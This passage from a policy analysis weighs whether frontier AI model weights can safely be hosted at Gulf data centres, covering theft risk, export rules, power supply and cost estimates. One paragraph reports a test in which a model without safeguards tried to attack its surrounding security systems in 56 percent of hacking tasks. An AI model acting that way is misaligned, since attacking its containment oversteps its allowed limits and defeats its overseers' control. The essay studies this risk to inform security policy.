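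OpenAI's published rules would still allow it to load Astra at Stargate UAE. Under the 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, and no rule requires them to consider where the weights will be. Yet OpenAI does treat a customer's location as a risk. It wrote that it was restricting access to its advanced cyber programme "in high-risk jurisdictions", without naming them. A country that is too risky for a customer account must also be too risky for the weights, since OpenAI can close an account but could not recover stolen weights. If OpenAI applied its Critical rule to a site abroad, it would have to set a security standard that covered attacks by the host state, and present technology probably could not meet it.

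### Build there, or China will

David Sacks has been the best-known supporter of building in the Gulf, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the May 2025 deals "extremely smart" and their critics naive. Brad Smith of Microsoft made a fuller case to a Senate committee that month. He said the race with China would depend mostly on whose technology the rest of the world adopts, and that the first supplier is hard to replace, as Washington learned from Huawei's 5G networks. On this view, if the United States refused to build in the Gulf, it would lose its influence over the software that Gulf governments will run on.

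The argument from Chinese competition is weaker for chips than for models, because Chinese companies are short of advanced chips. They do publish good models that anyone can download, so an Emirati ministry that could not get an American model on its own soil could run a Chinese one on its American chips. But an American model with published weights, such as either of the two gpt-oss models OpenAI released in August 2025, would also fill that gap. Chinese competition is therefore a stronger reason to have American technology in Abu Dhabi than to send the most secret weights there, unless Gulf customers insist on running the newest model locally.

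Supporters also say American sites lack power. RAND researchers estimated in January 2025 that AI data centres worldwide could need 68 GW by 2027, and warned that companies would build abroad if they could not get electricity at home. The whole Abu Dhabi campus would meet about 7 percent of that worldwide demand.

The power shortage affects training more than inference, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of power in one place. The RAND researchers thought a single training run could need 1 GW at one site by 2028 if growth continued, and few American grids can connect a customer of that size quickly. Training can also happen far from users. The energy argument for hosting in the Gulf is therefore strongest for training, but a training site is also the most damaging kind to lose, because its models are unreleased.

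Recent experience suggests that training can stay in the United States for now. OpenAI trained Astra in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi put the cluster at more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now cuts its training clusters off from the internet to contain its own models. If a cluster in the UAE were isolated the same way, supervising it from Virginia would depend on private lines through Emirati carriers.

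Inference needs more total power as use grows, but companies can divide the work among many smaller sites. Microsoft's first Emirati sites were only 30 MW each. An American company can find 30 MW at home much more easily than a gigawatt.

A company short of power could also send only its low-risk work abroad and keep the weights of its newest models in the United States. Suppose it needs 10 GW: 3 GW for training, 2 GW for serving its newest model and 5 GW for serving older and smaller ones. It could serve the older and smaller models from the Gulf, which would move half its demand abroad. These proportions are invented, and customers may abandon older models quickly, which would leave less work to move.

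### Build, with strict conditions

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's condition that approved American companies run the data centres and the cloud would keep G42's staff away from the accounts that can copy model weights. It would also put operations in the hands of people whom American courts can punish, but it would not protect against an Emirati search warrant.

The Biden administration preferred to limit the share of computing power that companies could place abroad. Under its diffusion rule, a large American cloud company seeking blanket approval had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 and asked for some of its limits to be tighter.

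A cap of this kind protects America's lead in computing power, since the host could never seize more than a small part of it. It does almost nothing to protect model weights, because a thief needs only one copy. A company with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could have put 70,000 of them in the UAE. A model with a trillion weights needs only about 25 chips, so the 70,000 permitted in the UAE could hold 2,800 copies.

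Restricting which models may go abroad limits the loss from a theft. A developer could send a model only after releasing a better one, so a thief would get a model that had already been surpassed. But older models can still be dangerous. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, so it can already help with serious attacks. Sol is also less obedient than Astra. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. A government that ran a stolen copy of Sol without monitoring could lose control of what it did.

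Conditions also work only if someone keeps enforcing them, and the July 2026 export rule apparently released G42 from its licence terms after eight months. A government would find it harder to waive a developer's decision about its next model. If OpenAI reviewed the site before loading each new model, and kept that model in the US whenever it found an unexplained gap in the logs or an unauthorised visitor, the UAE would have a new reason to comply every few months. The review would not punish a theft that left no trace, but it would limit the loss to the models already there.

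A developer could also delay a model with strong cyber abilities until defenders had used it to fix the flaws it can find. OpenAI already gives vetted defenders earlier and fuller access to Astra. A delay would reduce the harm from a leak but not eliminate it, because some machines never receive fixes.

### Keep frontier weights at home

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the largest clusters belong in the United States or close democratic allies. He thought a Gulf monarchy might steal the weights, or seize the data centres once the race to build powerful AI became intense, and that even an unspoken threat to do so would give it influence. He answered the argument that America lacks the power for these clusters by pointing to its natural gas, and blamed the shortage on permits and companies' climate promises.

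Dario Amodei of Anthropic has come close to this position. In an internal message that *Wired* published in July 2025, he wrote that Anthropic had pushed hard against large data centres in the Middle East. He feared that companies would compete to get ever closer to the region's governments unless some central authority stopped them. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that undemocratic governments could in principle seize large data centres on their soil and use the models inside, though this worried him less than China, which develops its own models.

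Anthropic's conduct shows how hard the position is to hold. The same internal message gave the company's reasons for seeking investment from the Gulf, and Microsoft's Emirati data centres probably store some of Anthropic's weights. Anthropic may have judged that Microsoft's security was good enough or that the models were not its most sensitive, but neither company has explained the decision.

Keeping model weights in the United States has a commercial cost, because some customers will not send their data abroad. A developer that refuses to serve them locally may lose their business to a less cautious American rival, and its refusal would then protect only its own models. This supports Amodei's case for a common rule, which the Commerce Department could impose by restoring a licence requirement for weights.

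Foreign governments also have reason to distrust a service that Washington can switch off, as they saw with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Hosting the models in a third country might satisfy some of them. A message takes roughly a tenth of a second to travel from Abu Dhabi to Frankfurt and back, so users would barely notice the delay. The Emirati government would have no police power over the site, and European law would protect Emirati citizens' data. But Washington could still order the American developer to stop providing the service.

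Keeping a model out of the Gulf would take away the Emirati state's best ways of getting its weights, but it would do little to stop Chinese spies, who can also target a site in Texas.

### Four models

The same assurances can be enough for one model and not for another, depending on what a leak would cost. As a rough calculation, suppose that hosting a model in Abu Dhabi earns the developer $200 million a year more than serving the same customers from abroad. If the model is a generation old and a leak would cost $1 billion, hosting is worthwhile as long as the chance of theft is below 20 percent a year.

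A model with critical cyber abilities could cause what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose that one theft in ten led to $200 billion in damage. The average theft would then cost $20 billion, and the $200 million a year from hosting would justify the risk only if the chance of theft were below 1 percent a year. The figures in this example are invented, but the checks at the Gulf sites could not show that the chance was that low. The developer would also collect the $200 million while other people suffered most of the damage.

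Conditional hosting is therefore reasonable for older models but, for now, a mistake for a model like Astra. The decision is harder for the newest model below the Critical level. It depends on how likely the Emirati government is to want a secret copy and how much a developer would lose by serving the Gulf from elsewhere.

| Model | What a leak would cost | Enough for those who say build | Enough for those who want strict conditions | Enough for those who want frontier weights at home |
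|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, such as gpt-oss | Nothing, since anyone can download it | Ordinary commercial contract | Checks on who uses the chips | The same checks, though some would still object to so many chips in the Gulf |
| Commercial model a generation old, such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Lost sales, and a capable hacking tool without monitoring; the loss shrinks as better models appear | Contract like the IGAA, with an American operator | American operator, confidential computing, keys held abroad, and a right to erase without the partner's consent | Same as for strict conditions, and only if the developer could accept the model becoming public |
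| Newest frontier model, below the Critical level | A training investment of perhaps billions, the developer's lead, and its safeguards against misuse | American operator, and the threat to withhold chips | All of the above, plus a treaty that bars searches and protects staff, limits on outbound data, and access logs sent abroad | None; serve it from the United States or a close ally |
| Model with critical cyber ability, such as GPT-6 Astra | All of the above, plus new ways into well-defended systems, including those that guard the next model | The developer's own judgement that its security is good enough | None available today; hardware would have to withstand a host that can open the server | None; serve it from the United States, with strict checks on users |
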